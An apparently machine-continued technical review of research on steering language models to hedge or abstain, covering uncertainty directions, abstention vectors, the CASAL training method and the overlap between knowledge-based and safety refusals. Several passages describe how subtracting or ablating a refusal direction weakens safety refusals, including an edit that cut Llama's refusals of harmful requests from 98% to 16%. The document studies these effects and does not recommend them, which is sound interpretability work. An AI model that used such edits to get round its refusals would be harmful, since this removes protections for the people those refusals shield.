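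Semantic and verbal uncertainty often differ. In Llama 3.1 8B, their correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA, three sets of short factual questions. Ji and colleagues reasoned that an answer is likely to be a hallucination if it sounds certain but the model's sampled answers differ in meaning. A logistic regression using both measures predicted hallucinations better than semantic uncertainty alone in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, raising AUROC by 5.5 points on average.

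Part of this gain follows from the definitions. An abstention has high verbal uncertainty and can't count as a hallucination, so any measure that distinguishes abstentions from answers will help to predict hallucinations. In each of the three models, the gain was largest on PopQA, where abstentions were also most common. Repeating the test on only the questions that the model answered would show whether hedged wording also improves the prediction of which answers are wrong.

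### A direction for expressed doubt

To find their direction, Ji and colleagues told each model to answer in one sentence and hedge if it was unsure, and had Llama 3.1 70B score the replies for VU. At each layer, they averaged the activations at the last token of questions with a VU of at least 0.9, and subtracted the same average for questions with a VU of at most 0.05. They steered the middle and later layers, such as layers 15 to 31 in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the direction at every token made replies sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction from TriviaQA also worked on the other two datasets.

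In the judge's sample scores, even a heavily hedged answer has a VU of about 0.4, so the 0.9 cutoff for the average over several replies is hard to reach unless the model abstains nearly every time. The direction therefore mostly contrasts questions the model declines with questions it answers without hedging. It is probably closer to an abstention direction that produces hedges when applied at low strength.

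The paper's Manhattan example fits this interpretation. Without steering, Llama correctly named the Harlem River. At α = 0.14 and 0.70, it wrote that it was unsure about the third river but still named it correctly. At α = 1.4, it no longer gave the name and wrote that it was unable to verify it.

### Setting the strength from the mismatch

A fixed strength would add doubt to every answer. Ji and colleagues instead set it for each question from the gap between the two kinds of uncertainty, and steered only when their detector flagged a likely hallucination:

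α = clip(SE ÷ ln N − VU, 0, α_max)

Here N is the number of sampled answers, and the clip function keeps the result between 0 and α_max. For the McDonald's question, SE ÷ ln N is 0.62, so if the model's VU were 0.20, the strength would be 0.42. If the model's wording already expressed more doubt than its samples justified, the strength would be 0, so the method can only add doubt. The cap, α_max, was 1.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.4 for Mistral 7B, 3.0 for Qwen2.5 7B and 4.0 for Llama 3.1 70B. The gap between SE ÷ ln N and VU can't exceed 1, so the last two caps would never apply unless the researchers also rescaled the gap, which the printed formula doesn't show.

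The table shows percentages of all replies before and after steering, averaged over the three datasets. Before steering, almost every false answer was confident.

| Model | Confident false answers | All false answers | Right answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
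| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Confident hallucinations fell by about 30% in relative terms, and the models lost few right answers. But much of the improvement came from abstention. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident hallucinations fell by 10.1 points. False answers overall fell by 6.7 points, and the other 3.4 points were false answers that now carried a hedge. In Mistral, the split was 11.5 and 6.3. Hedging accounted for more than half of the drop only in Qwen (8.5 of 13.5 points) and the larger Llama (3.5 of 6.2).

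In Llama 3.1 8B, the edit removed about 21% of the false answers but only 4% of the right ones, whereas the low-confidence vector in Gemma 3 removed more than half of both. This selectivity comes mainly from the rule for choosing where and how strongly to steer, which depends on asking the same question ten times. When Ji and colleagues kept the rule but replaced the direction with random vectors, Llama's rate of confident hallucinations on TriviaQA still fell from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the real direction. The direction mattered much more on NQ-Open, where the rate fell from 40.2% to 26.2% with the real direction and to 35.2% with random vectors.

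Sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried linear probes that estimated both kinds of uncertainty from the model's activations at the end of the question. With the probes, confident hallucinations fell only to 22.3% on TriviaQA and from 33.7% to 29.7% on PopQA. Random vectors reduced them further on both datasets when the researchers used sampled answers to choose where to apply them. For these questions, choosing the right answers to steer mattered more than the direction of the steering vector.

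Ji and colleagues also report that wording and semantic uncertainty became better aligned, with the average correlation in Llama 3.1 8B rising from 0.34 to 0.55. Some improvement was to be expected because semantic uncertainty determined the steering strength. They found that incorrect replies sounded more doubtful after steering while correct ones hardly changed, but their figures for incorrect replies appear to include abstentions. On PopQA, abstentions grew from 56% to 71% of Llama's replies that weren't correct, and the average VU of incorrect replies rose from 0.61 to 0.73. The extra abstentions alone could explain that increase. The study doesn't compare how often hedged and unhedged answers were wrong after steering, which would have been the most direct test of whether the doubt was justified.

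### Certainty in box puzzles

It is hard to say how doubtful a model should sound when it answers a factual question. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, used puzzles in which logic determines how doubtful the answer should be. For example, if a pencil is in a red, white or blue box and isn't in the white one, it *might* be in the blue one. If it isn't in the red one either, it *is* in the blue one.

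Qwen3-4B received 150 puzzles with a settled answer and 300 without. The model was reliably certain about those with a settled answer. On those without one, it was wrongly certain 14% of the time when it completed a sentence about the object, 27% when the prompt allowed "I don't know" and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

The researchers then looked for the transcoder features that produced the hedged wording, in layers 20 to 29 of 36, using puzzles the model had got right. They ranked features by how differently they activated on open and settled puzzles, and separately by how strongly they pushed the next word toward "might" and "could" or toward "is" and "did". They averaged the two ranks, excluded features on which the two measures disagreed, and kept the top 20 for uncertainty.

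Multiplying these features by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 on open puzzles lowered the rate of correct hedging from 99% to 69%, 39%, 16% and 0%. Doing the same to random sets of 20 features had no effect. Each feature stayed between zero and its usual value, so this is better evidence that the model uses the features than any result for Gemma's entity latents. Suppressing the top 20 features for certainty also had no effect. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that Qwen sounds certain by default and hedges only when a small group of features overrides this. Lindsey and colleagues proposed the opposite default for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Kazei's account of a smaller Qwen3 model is similar.

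The features may be closely tied to word choice, since the researchers selected them partly for promoting "might" and "could". Influential features in their circuit have labels such as "variations of could" and "possibility". Removing them could stop the model from expressing doubt without changing its judgment. However, tripling the same 20 features also changed 30 of 82 overconfident answers to "I don't know" and corrected some errors in Chinese and Italian, so they must represent something broader than two English verbs. They hardly affected numerical ratings, where only 1 of 241 overconfident scores dropped below 5.

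Strengthening the features also corrected most of the overconfident sentences. Of 34 errors, none changed at 1×, 23 changed at 1.5× and 32 at 2.5×. In these errors, the uncertainty-specific features that were active at all had about 68% of their usual activation. If the top 20 features were similarly weak and the multiplier applied to their current values, 1.5× would roughly restore their normal level. But the researchers strengthened the features only on puzzles Qwen had got wrong. They didn't test the same edit on settled puzzles, so the results can't show whether Qwen became better at hedging or just hedged more.

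### Probable and improbable events

In a second test, Mazzaccara and colleagues used 70 questions about probable events, such as whether someone could start a fire using kindling, and 70 about improbable ones, such as whether someone could chop a carrot using a sword. They clamped the same 20 features at 1 to 5 times their usual values from the puzzles and had Claude Haiku rate how certain each reply sounded.

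On probable items, steering at 1× moved some replies from "somewhat certain" to "somewhat uncertain", and stronger steering had no further effect. Replies that sounded very certain stayed that way. On improbable items, the shift grew as steering strength increased, and some replies became very uncertain.

The clamped values were the same in both groups, so the difference must come from the rest of the model's computation. If the features only inserted hedge words, raising them fivefold should have affected both groups similarly. More likely, they push the model toward doubt, but other information can outweigh that push. The model has so much support for starting a fire with kindling that raising the features further has no effect.

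This sensitivity to content is encouraging, but it concerns how plausible an event is rather than how likely the answer is to be wrong. Someone could certainly chop a carrot with a sword, so "yes" is as correct there as it is for kindling. Under steering, one reply changed from correctly calling this "certainly possible" to describing the scenario as unusual and impractical, which is also fair.

Part of the asymmetry could also come from the rating scale. If most replies about probable events were far from the boundary between two labels, an equally strong edit would change fewer of their ratings. Comparing the probabilities of "can" and "could" before and after each edit would help rule this out. The study also covers only one small model, with its reasoning mode turned off.

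### Doubt that readers can use

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) built four directions, for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty, by contrasting words for doubt with words for certainty. Their combined readings at the end of a model's reasoning separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.68 in three models, among replies of similar length. Steering along the directions made Qwen3.5-27B hesitate even on simple questions. Each edit to the prompt's tokens was small, at 4% to 9% of the residual vector's length in the ambiguity example, but the researchers applied it at 23 layers. They illustrate the effect with sample replies and don't measure whether the added doubt matched the model's errors.

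Yona and colleagues warn that a model could also learn to sound uncertain through a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. Its hedging would then depend on how familiar the name is, and it would not hedge a false claim about a famous person. Overall faithfulness scores can hide this failure if the model is usually confident. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, a 2025 study of fine-tuning, uses a stricter score that weights different levels of confidence evenly. Wording that perfectly matches the model's confidence scores 1, and wording unrelated to it scores 0.5.

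Accurate hedges also only partly protect readers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers placed hedges on exactly the turns where an AI partner was wrong. People still accepted 34% of those turns, down from 59% without hedges, and their acceptance of correct turns didn't change significantly. When the hedges instead followed the model's own uncertainty, 69% of them were on wrong turns. Acceptance of correct turns with a mistaken hedge fell from 87% to 49%, and acceptance of errors without a hedge rose from 56% to 62%. The differences in this condition weren't statistically significant, but the rise points to a risk that readers may trust a model's unhedged answers more once it hedges others.

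## Whether ignorance, ambiguity and harm share a direction for declining

A vector that makes a model abstain may strengthen a general tendency to decline, which ambiguous questions and harmful requests also trigger, rather than one specific to missing knowledge. Researchers can test this by comparing questions that a model should decline for different reasons. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention research, sorts these reasons by whether they lie in the question, the model's knowledge or human values. Itai and colleagues fitted a direction for each reason and checked whether steering along one changed how the model handled questions it should decline for the other reasons.

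### Changing one part of a question

Each of their pairs has a question the model should decline and a nearly identical one it should answer. For ambiguity, they mostly removed a detail that picks out a single answer, such as the year in a question about when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real name with an invented one, as in the *Starlight Reverie* example. For harm, they turned harmful instructions into benign ones with the same sentence frame. Another language model, Kimi-K3, wrote and checked the pairs.

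They fitted each direction in Qwen3-4B on 64 pairs of questions and tested it on another 128 pairs (256 questions). The model can write out its reasoning before it answers or reply directly. At every layer, they added or subtracted up to 32 units of each direction.

The main results are for 16 units. At some middle layers, adding a direction raised the abstention rate on ambiguous questions and on questions about invented names. It also raised the over-abstention rate for all three kinds of question. Subtracting a direction lowered the abstention rate for all three. Itai and colleagues plot most of these rates without listing the values. Without steering, Qwen already declined every harmful test request, so adding a direction couldn't raise that rate. Qwen also declined so few answerable questions that subtracting a direction could hardly lower the over-abstention rate.

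Random directions had no systematic effect, though the researchers ran that control only once. Whether the model reasoned before answering made little difference to which layers mattered. Across layers, abstention rates with and without reasoning correlated at 0.94, and over-abstention rates at 0.93.

### Why matched pairs give a stronger direction

The researchers also fitted directions on unrelated datasets. For missing knowledge, they subtracted the average for real users' questions from the average for questions about an invented world. These directions had smaller effects for all three reasons for declining, with and without reasoning.

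The unrelated questions also differed in topic and phrasing, which can dilute the direction. Suppose the difference of averages is

r = a·u + b·n

where u is a vector of length 1 for the reason to decline, and n is another, at right angles to it, for differences in topic and phrasing. After scaling r to length 1, only a/√(a² + b²) of each unit points along u. If a is 3 and b is 4, a push of 16 units moves the model 9.6 units along u and 12.8 along n. If matching the questions cuts b to 1, the same push moves it 15.2 units along u and 5.1 along n.

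However, the comparison favoured the matched directions because all the test questions were matched pairs too. Any quirk of Kimi-K3's invented names could therefore have affected both the direction and the test questions. Itai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the directions on questions from other sources.

Matching also can't remove differences that come with the changed words. In the missing-knowledge pairs, only the name changes, so the direction contrasts invented names with real ones. It could represent whether the name is familiar rather than whether the model knows the fact. The experiment doesn't test the direction on familiar names paired with unknown facts.

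### Steering with the wrong direction

Steering along either the missing-knowledge direction or the harm direction changed the rates for the other two kinds of question. Steering along the ambiguity direction changed the rate for questions about invented names but not for harmful requests.

In one example, the researchers asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. Qwen at first wrote in its reasoning that it didn't recall anyone of that name, and it did not name an actress. After the researchers subtracted the harm direction, Qwen described Trenton in its reasoning as a main character and named an invented actress, Emily Lacey. The question is harmless, so this direction affects more than the response to harm. Itai and colleagues warn that, conversely, an edit meant to reduce excessive abstention could weaken safety refusals.

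Some of these cross-effects may come from how the questions were labeled. One question labeled "ambiguous" asked who edits the *Canberra Times* without giving a date. Qwen's stated reason for declining was that it had no up-to-date information, which is a lack of knowledge. Subtracting the missing-knowledge direction therefore acted on the reason Qwen had given, and it made Qwen invent an editor.

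### How little a small cosine proves

At the layers where each direction worked best, the cosine was 0.163 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.190 between missing knowledge and harm, and 0.092 between ambiguity and harm. These layers were 20, 19 and 17, so the cosines compare directions from different depths. Random vectors with 2,560 dimensions usually have cosines within about 0.04 of zero, so the overlap is probably real, but it is small. Even the largest cosine means an angle of 79 degrees, with less than 4% of one direction's squared length lying along the other.

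A small overlap might still be enough to cause the cross-effects. Pushing 16 units along the harm direction moves the model about 3 units (16 × 0.190) along the missing-knowledge direction, and the matched directions had noticeable effects even at low strengths. Overlap alone can't explain why the cross-effects are asymmetric, since the cosine between two directions is the same whichever one is steered. The asymmetry is more likely because Qwen declines harmful requests by a wide margin, so a small push doesn't change those decisions.

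For comparison, Kazei found three directions in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B for a single behaviour, declining for lack of knowledge. One came from a linear probe, one from an SAE latent and one from a direct search for an effective edit. The directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart (cosines of 0.64 to 0.16), but pushing along any of them made most of the previously wrong replies begin like refusals. Two directions can therefore have a cosine as low as 0.16 and still have the same effect on behaviour.

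Only about a third of those replies went on to decline, and Kazei got the same share by forcing the opening word without steering. The three directions may have little in common beyond their effect on how a reply begins.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a similar result for 11 kinds of declining, including responses to incomplete and indeterminate requests. Missing knowledge was not a separate category. Cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, yet in Gemma 2 9B, steering along any of them raised refusals to at least 92% on both benign prompts and prompts the model should decline. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. The direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while some of the safety directions produced references to harm or the law.

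The researchers built this test set so that the unedited model declined exactly half of each group. The edits therefore had no selectivity to reduce, and the test shows only that none of the directions added much selectivity.

### Making every question unanswerable

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) show more clearly how strong steering affects selectivity. They gave models a passage and a question that the passage might not answer, which let them control whether information was missing. They tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on four datasets, each with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" when the passage didn't contain the answer.

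At each layer, and at each token between the question and the reply, they computed a difference of averages between the two kinds of question. They then added each of these candidates to the model's activations on validation questions and kept the one with the highest score:

ψ = mean of [log p − log(1 − p)]

where p is the probability that the reply starts with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". This rule does nothing to reward selectivity. The mean covers both kinds of question, so a direction that raised p for all of them would beat one that raised it equally far for the unanswerable half alone.

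When used to detect unanswerable questions, the direction identified an average of 84% of them in Llama and 82% in Gemma when the researchers fitted and tested it on the same dataset. On other datasets, this fell by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for a trained classifier. With a new threshold, the direction also partly worked on questions that are unanswerable for other reasons. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 71–79% on a set that included subjective and philosophical questions, but 59–62% on questions with false assumptions. The direction therefore isn't limited to questions about passages, though it doesn't cover every reason for declining equally well.

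Steering along this direction had a much less selective effect. The table shows the average abstention rates at the two extremes, with the d′ and c calculated from them.

| Steering strength | Unanswerable declined | Answerable declined | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% | 1.19 | 1.46 |
| +2 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 0.19 | −1.76 |

Given 1,000 answerable and 1,000 unanswerable questions, the model at −2 would decline 214, of which 194 (91%) are unanswerable. At +2 it would decline 1,920, of which 968 (50%) are unanswerable, so a reader who saw it decline would learn almost nothing about whether the passage contained the answer.

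This is worse than a change in willingness to decline alone. If d′ had stayed at 1.19, a model that declined 96.8% of unanswerable questions would have declined about 75% of answerable ones. The size of the loss is uncertain because the rates are averages over several datasets, and small errors in rates near 100% change d′ a lot. For example, if the true rate for unanswerable questions were 98.8%, d′ would be 0.59. With either rate, the model lost most of its selectivity.

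The rescaling that models apply before each block could explain some of this. Suppose the vector for an unanswerable question has a reading of 2 along the direction, the vector for an answerable one has a reading of 0, and both have 5 units at right angles to it. Rescaling each vector to length 1 gives readings of 0.37 and 0. Adding 10 units along the direction to both original vectors raises their readings to 12 and 10, which become 0.92 and 0.89 after rescaling. The difference before rescaling is still 2, but the difference that later layers receive falls from 0.37 to 0.03.

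A direction can carry information about a specific reason for declining and still control declining in general when researchers steer strongly along it.

### Safety refusals and missing knowledge compared

Two studies from 2026 compared the directions for missing knowledge and safety refusals and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* that the two directions are closely aligned. They wrote 213 sets of four similar questions. One set might ask how to find the phone number of a fictional character, a private individual, the Library of Congress and a building's management office. The model should decline the first for lack of knowledge and the second for privacy. The other two are answerable controls.

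For each reason to decline, the researchers computed a direction as the difference between the model's average activations on questions it should decline and on their controls. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 in six models, three of which the researchers had fine-tuned further to decline in both situations. In two newer models, it was 0.72 and 0.78.

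In the 2026 workshop paper *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan also subtracted averages but found a mean cosine of only 0.049 across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Son and colleagues' figures come from the best layer, which inflates them, but Aaliyan's highest value at any layer was still only 0.183. That is close to the 0.190 that Itai and colleagues found for missing knowledge and harm.

The choice of questions could account for part of the disagreement. Suppose the direction for reason k is

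rₖ = uₖ + qₖv

where uₖ is the trace of the reason itself, such as an invented name, and v is a shared signal that the model is about to decline. The weight qₖ is how much more often the model declines questions with that reason than questions without it. If the u vectors and v all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, then

cosine = q₁q₂ ÷ √((1 + q₁²)(1 + q₂²))

When the model declines every question it should decline and answers the rest, both weights are 1 and the cosine is 0.5. If it declines only 30% of the knowledge questions, the cosine drops to 0.20, even though the shared signal hasn't changed.

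A model's activations can carry a trace of a reason to decline even when the model answers. In *Abstention Geometry*, a 2026 forum post, a linear probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions in Llama 3.1 8B with 97.4% balanced accuracy. Yet the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and, by the post's counts, 27% of the answerable ones. A small judge model supplied those labels, and the author checked only 15 of them by hand.

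Son and colleagues kept only sets that all six models handled as intended, so both of their directions come from comparing questions the models declined with questions they answered. Itai and colleagues labelled questions by what the model should do, which would lower the cosine. But that labelling can't explain Aaliyan's result. Llama abstained on 82% of the knowledge questions and refused 98% of the harmful ones. If it declined none of the controls, those rates would give a cosine of about 0.44 in the simple model.

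Son and colleagues' controls may have raised the similarity they measured between the two directions. They had a language model write the controls, and their instructions favoured public institutions and official contacts for both reasons for declining. In the phone-number example, both subtractions therefore compare an individual with an institution, which would make the directions more alike even if the model handled the two reasons separately. They note that the two controls were more alike than the two questions the model should decline, and conclude that shared sentence templates don't explain the similarity between those questions. But the controls would also be more alike if both had drifted toward official bodies.

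They also split each direction into a common part and a specific part, and report that the common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1. This adds no evidence beyond the cosine, because they defined the common direction as the one halfway between the two. The common part's length is therefore always √((1 + cosine)/2), which is 0.71 even for two directions at right angles.

In separate evidence from Son and colleagues, a probe trained on safety refusals classified the knowledge questions and their controls with 80–86% accuracy, while a probe trained on knowledge questions reached only 58–63% on the safety ones. They suggest that a shared signal first leads a model to decline, and that its last layers then specify the grounds. A simpler explanation for the asymmetry is that a probe trained on knowledge questions can rely on invented names, which are an easy cue, and will then fail on safety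 questions, which don't contain them. Son and colleagues also kept each probe's original threshold, and Lavi and colleagues found that resetting it can greatly improve how well a direction transfers.

Son and colleagues found that adding either direction to the fine-tuned models made them decline more of the control questions, with a strong effect in Llama and a weak one in Gemma. The controls were answerable, so all the extra refusals were mistakes and the experiment provides no evidence of selectivity. The researchers did not test the effect of removing a direction.

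In Aaliyan, an edit that cut Llama's safety refusals from 98% to 16% caused no statistically significant change in its abstention on knowledge questions, which was 82% before and 88% after. This is better evidence of separation than the cosines, because abstention should have fallen too if both behaviors depended mainly on one shared signal. The low cosine is less informative because removing the knowledge direction had only a weak effect, so that direction may not be the one Llama uses when it abstains.

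This seems to conflict with the Susie Trenton example, where weakening the harm direction made Qwen invent an actress. However, the two results come from different models and different kinds of edit. Removing a direction changes little when a question's activations have almost no component along it, whereas subtracting a fixed amount can push the activations for any question outside their natural range. A model could therefore abstain without using the harm direction and still start to invent answers when researchers subtract enough of it.

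## Using these directions to reduce hallucination

Researchers designed most of the experiments so far to explain how models work. An edit that could stop a model from giving false answers without losing many correct ones would also be useful in practice.

A model can lower its hallucination rate simply by answering fewer questions, even if it withholds answers at random. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare two hypothetical models, a cautious one that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and a bolder one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The cautious model gives false answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the bolder one, but it also gives right answers to only about 5%, compared with 72%. Refusal counts can mislead too. In Vicentino's ablation, fewer refusals on known names came with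 more wrong answers.

### Training one layer to do the steering

An edit that adds the same vector to every question can't be very selective. Ji and colleagues made hedging depend on the model's uncertainty, but they had to sample ten answers for every question asked. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, sample the answers before training and build the result into the model's weights, so their method adds no steps at run time.

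Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled ten answers to each question and labelled it known if at least seven were right and unknown if at least seven were wrong. They dropped the rest, about 8% of the questions in the web part of TriviaQA. The labels therefore reflect whether the model can answer the question, which is better than labelling a whole name as known. But the dropped questions are the ones on which it is hardest to decide whether to abstain.

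The researchers then averaged the residual vectors at the last token of the question, at layer 16 of 32. With v as the unknown average minus the known one, the steering targets are

t(x) = a(x) + αv for an unknown question

t(x) = a(x) − αv for a known question

where a(x) is the original vector and α is 4. The two group averages start one v apart, and the targets put them nine v apart.

Finally, they trained a small part of layer 16's feed-forward block to bring the layer's output, â(x), close to the targets. The loss is

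L = mean over unknown ‖t(x) − â(x)‖² + mean over known ‖t(x) − â(x)‖²

and the trained weights replace the old ones. All other layers stay the same.

The layer doesn't receive a label when someone asks a new question, so it has to work out which way to push from the activations it receives. Let q be the probability, given those activations and equal weight for the two groups, that the question is unknown. The output that minimises the loss is the weighted average of the two targets:

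â(x) = a(x) + α(2q − 1)v

If q is 0.5, the layer adds nothing. If q is 0.9, it adds 3.2v, and if q is 0.1, it subtracts 3.2v. The real layer can only approximate this rule, but the rule shows why CASAL can be selective. CASAL trains a detector of unanswerable questions and uses its output to set the direction and strength of the steering.

The loss covers only the last token of the question, but the new weights act on every token, so they could have damaged other abilities. Yang and colleagues found almost no change on general tests. For example, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 77.5% to 77.0%.

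### Right answers lost and wrong answers avoided

Yang and colleagues compared CASAL with three common kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example replies, DPO trains it on pairs of better and worse replies, and GRPO samples several replies from the model and rewards the good ones. The table shows results for models trained on the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA and tested on the web part. d′ is calculated from the first two columns.

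| Method | Unknown answered | Known declined | Known answered correctly | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.7% | 7.9% | 95.8% | 1.39 |
| SFT | 35.4% | 15.1% | 90.3% | 1.41 |
| DPO | 33.8% | 16.3% | 88.1% | 1.40 |
| GRPO | 33.1% | 18.1% | 87.3% | 1.35 |
| CASAL | 32.4% | 11.7% | 90.1% | 1.65 |

The three standard methods made the model more likely to decline questions without improving its ability to tell known questions from unknown ones. CASAL improved that ability modestly. On the Wikipedia questions, it cut the share of unknown questions the model answered from 48.2% to 20.5% and the share of known questions it declined from 9.1% to 8.3%. This raised d′, which measures how well the model separates the two kinds of question, from 1.38 to 2.21. Much of this gain disappeared when the questions came from another source.

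Whether the tradeoff is acceptable depends on what share of the questions the model knows the answers to. The web part of TriviaQA has nearly three known questions for each unknown one. In PopQA, which asks about more obscure entities, the ratio is almost reversed. The next table applies the test results to 1,000 questions split in each dataset's proportions, excluding questions the researchers dropped.

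| Outcome per 1,000 questions | TriviaQA web, before → after | PopQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Known, right answer | 703 → 661 | 241 → 223 |
| Known, wrong or withheld | 31 → 73 | 24 → 42 |
| Unknown, answered (mostly wrong) | 135 → 86 | 547 → 172 |
| Unknown, withheld | 131 → 180 | 189 → 564 |

On PopQA, CASAL avoids about 375 mostly wrong answers and loses 18 right ones, a trade most users would accept. On TriviaQA, it avoids 49 mostly wrong answers and loses 42 right ones. The hallucination rate on unknown TriviaQA questions still falls by more than a third, but the trade is poor unless a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

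The second row can't be split further because the published measures overlap. A reply counts as correct if it contains the right answer and as an abstention if it contains a stock phrase, so the same reply can count as both. Before training, the correct and abstention rates for known PopQA questions add up to 109%.

String matching also makes the hallucination rate imprecise, because the rate is the share of replies to unknown questions that contain no listed abstention phrase. The printed list lacks "unable to verify", which the trained model often writes, so either the list is incomplete or the rate is too high. The rate can also be too low. One reply says the model has no information on Prince Louis, Duke of Nemours, then offers a different royal who might be the right one. This counts as an abstention even if the second part is invented.

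Yang and colleagues also trained on TriviaQA and tested on the players, films, cities and songs from Ferrando and colleagues' study. CASAL answered 11.7% of the unknown questions and declined 13.8% of the known ones. GRPO came closest, with rates of 12.8% and 17.3%, and SFT had rates of 23.1% and 29.8%. The reported improvement over the untrained model is less reliable, because two of the untrained model's figures are identical to those for TriviaQA's web questions.

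CASAL also works in OLMoE, a *mixture-of-experts* model that passes each token through only 8 of the 64 sub-networks, or experts, in each layer. Known and unknown questions mostly activated the same experts. Training the experts without changing how the model chooses between them cut hallucinations on unknown questions by 42.9%, with no change in accuracy on known ones. In a model that answers questions about images, CASAL reduced the share of unknown questions answered from 72% to 33% for photographs of food and from 76% to 31% for landmarks. Abstention on known questions rose from 14% to 25% for food but stayed near 3% for landmarks.

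### Why success doesn't show prior use

CASAL works partly because Llama's later layers already respond to a large push along v by abstaining. This shows that v can control abstention, but the untrained model may have relied on it very little. Layer 16 was trained using the researchers' labels, which determined the direction to push each question, and targets that put the two groups much further apart than they naturally are. The trained layer can also use information that the original layer did not write along v.

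The same procedure could make a model decline questions about geography. Researchers would label questions by topic and train the layer to push activations along v for the geography questions. If the model then declined them, this would not show that the original model had used v to decide whether to answer them.

Yang and colleagues found that hallucinations fell as known and unknown questions moved further apart in the model's activations, with a fitted curve explaining 94.5% of the variation. They take this as a sign that CASAL makes better use of the model's knowledge. But CASAL's loss rewards this separation, so the separation would grow during training whether or not the original model used it.

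Che and Li swapped values along v between known and unknown questions in Gemma. Doing this both before and after training would be more informative. If removing the "unknown" value barely reduced abstention in the original model but greatly reduced it in the trained one, training would have made abstention depend on v.

Yang and colleagues also compared CASAL with ordinary steering at run time. Both reduced hallucinations, but run-time steering at late layers lowered accuracy on known questions from about 90% to 10%. This doesn't show that building steering into the weights is better, because CASAL also has a learned detector. A fairer comparison would use run-time steering that a probe switches on only for questions it identifies as unknown.

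### Invented diseases and real airports

Moderate steering at run time can apparently preserve most answers about real things. For *Where Confabulation Lives* (2025), Ardoin, Cai and Wunder wrote roughly 1,500 questions in eight categories, including celebrities, proteins, airports and law. Half the entities were real, and half were invented names for which a web search found no major results.

They read Llama 3 8B's activations at layer 14, at the last token of the prompt. Before averaging each group, they applied *sparse principal component analysis*, which finds a few main patterns of variation, each involving only some of the activation vector's numbers. They then subtracted one group's average from the other's in this reduced space and converted the difference back into a direction in the original activation space. A classifier trained this way on questions about celebrities sorted questions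 from the other categories with 95.8% accuracy.

Classifiers fitted on tasks that don't require knowledge, such as giving the last letter of a celebrity's name, mostly did little better than chance on the ordinary questions. Ardoin and colleagues conclude that their signal reflects how the model responds to a request for facts, not merely whether the name is familiar. But the classifiers could also have failed to transfer because the method finds the largest patterns of variation, which may have nothing to do with familiarity when the task is about spelling. Applying the original classifier to the spelling questions would be a better test.

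Ardoin and colleagues used the celebrity direction to steer the model on the other categories. Asked about the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", the unedited model listed headaches and numbness, while the steered model replied that no such disorder exists. Stronger steering produced fewer invented answers. At moderate strengths the model still gave information about real entities, but at extreme strengths it treated them as unknown too. They plot these rates but do not give the numbers, and they acknowledge that a practical method would need much more testing.

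"Still gave information" is also a weak standard for known entities, because the judge checked whether a reply contained information about the entity but not whether it was true. In one of the paper's examples, the unedited model's reply includes the claim that Hangzhou's airport serves over 1.5 million passengers a day, far more than any airport in the world handles. An edit that preserves false answers like this could appear harmless.

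### Questions that an image can't answer

A model may also need to abstain because the evidence it is given is insufficient. *Dr. No* describes an attempt to steer LLaVA 1.6, a model that reads images and text, toward declining unanswerable questions. The researchers made unanswerable versions of questions about photographs by swapping the image, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise or removing the right option. They then looked for SAE latents that separated the questions the model correctly declined from those it correctly answered.

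The edit adds the directions of the top three abstention latents and subtracts those of the top three answering latents. A *gate* scales the edit for each question:

g = σ((u − τ) ÷ T)

Here u is the average activation of the abstention latents at the last token of the prompt. The researchers set τ halfway between the average u for declined questions and the average u for answered questions, and T to a quarter of the distance between those averages. The gate therefore applies σ(2), or 88% of the full push, when u equals the average for declined questions, and 12% when it equals the average for answered questions. Like CASAL, this method pushes mainly where the model already shows signs of declining to answer, but the gate runs alongside the model instead of becoming part of its weights.

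The table shows the results on UNK-VQA, a multiple-choice test with an "Unanswerable" option.

| Method | Answerable, answered correctly | Unanswerable, declined |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Prompt encouraging abstention | 6.1% | 93.8% |
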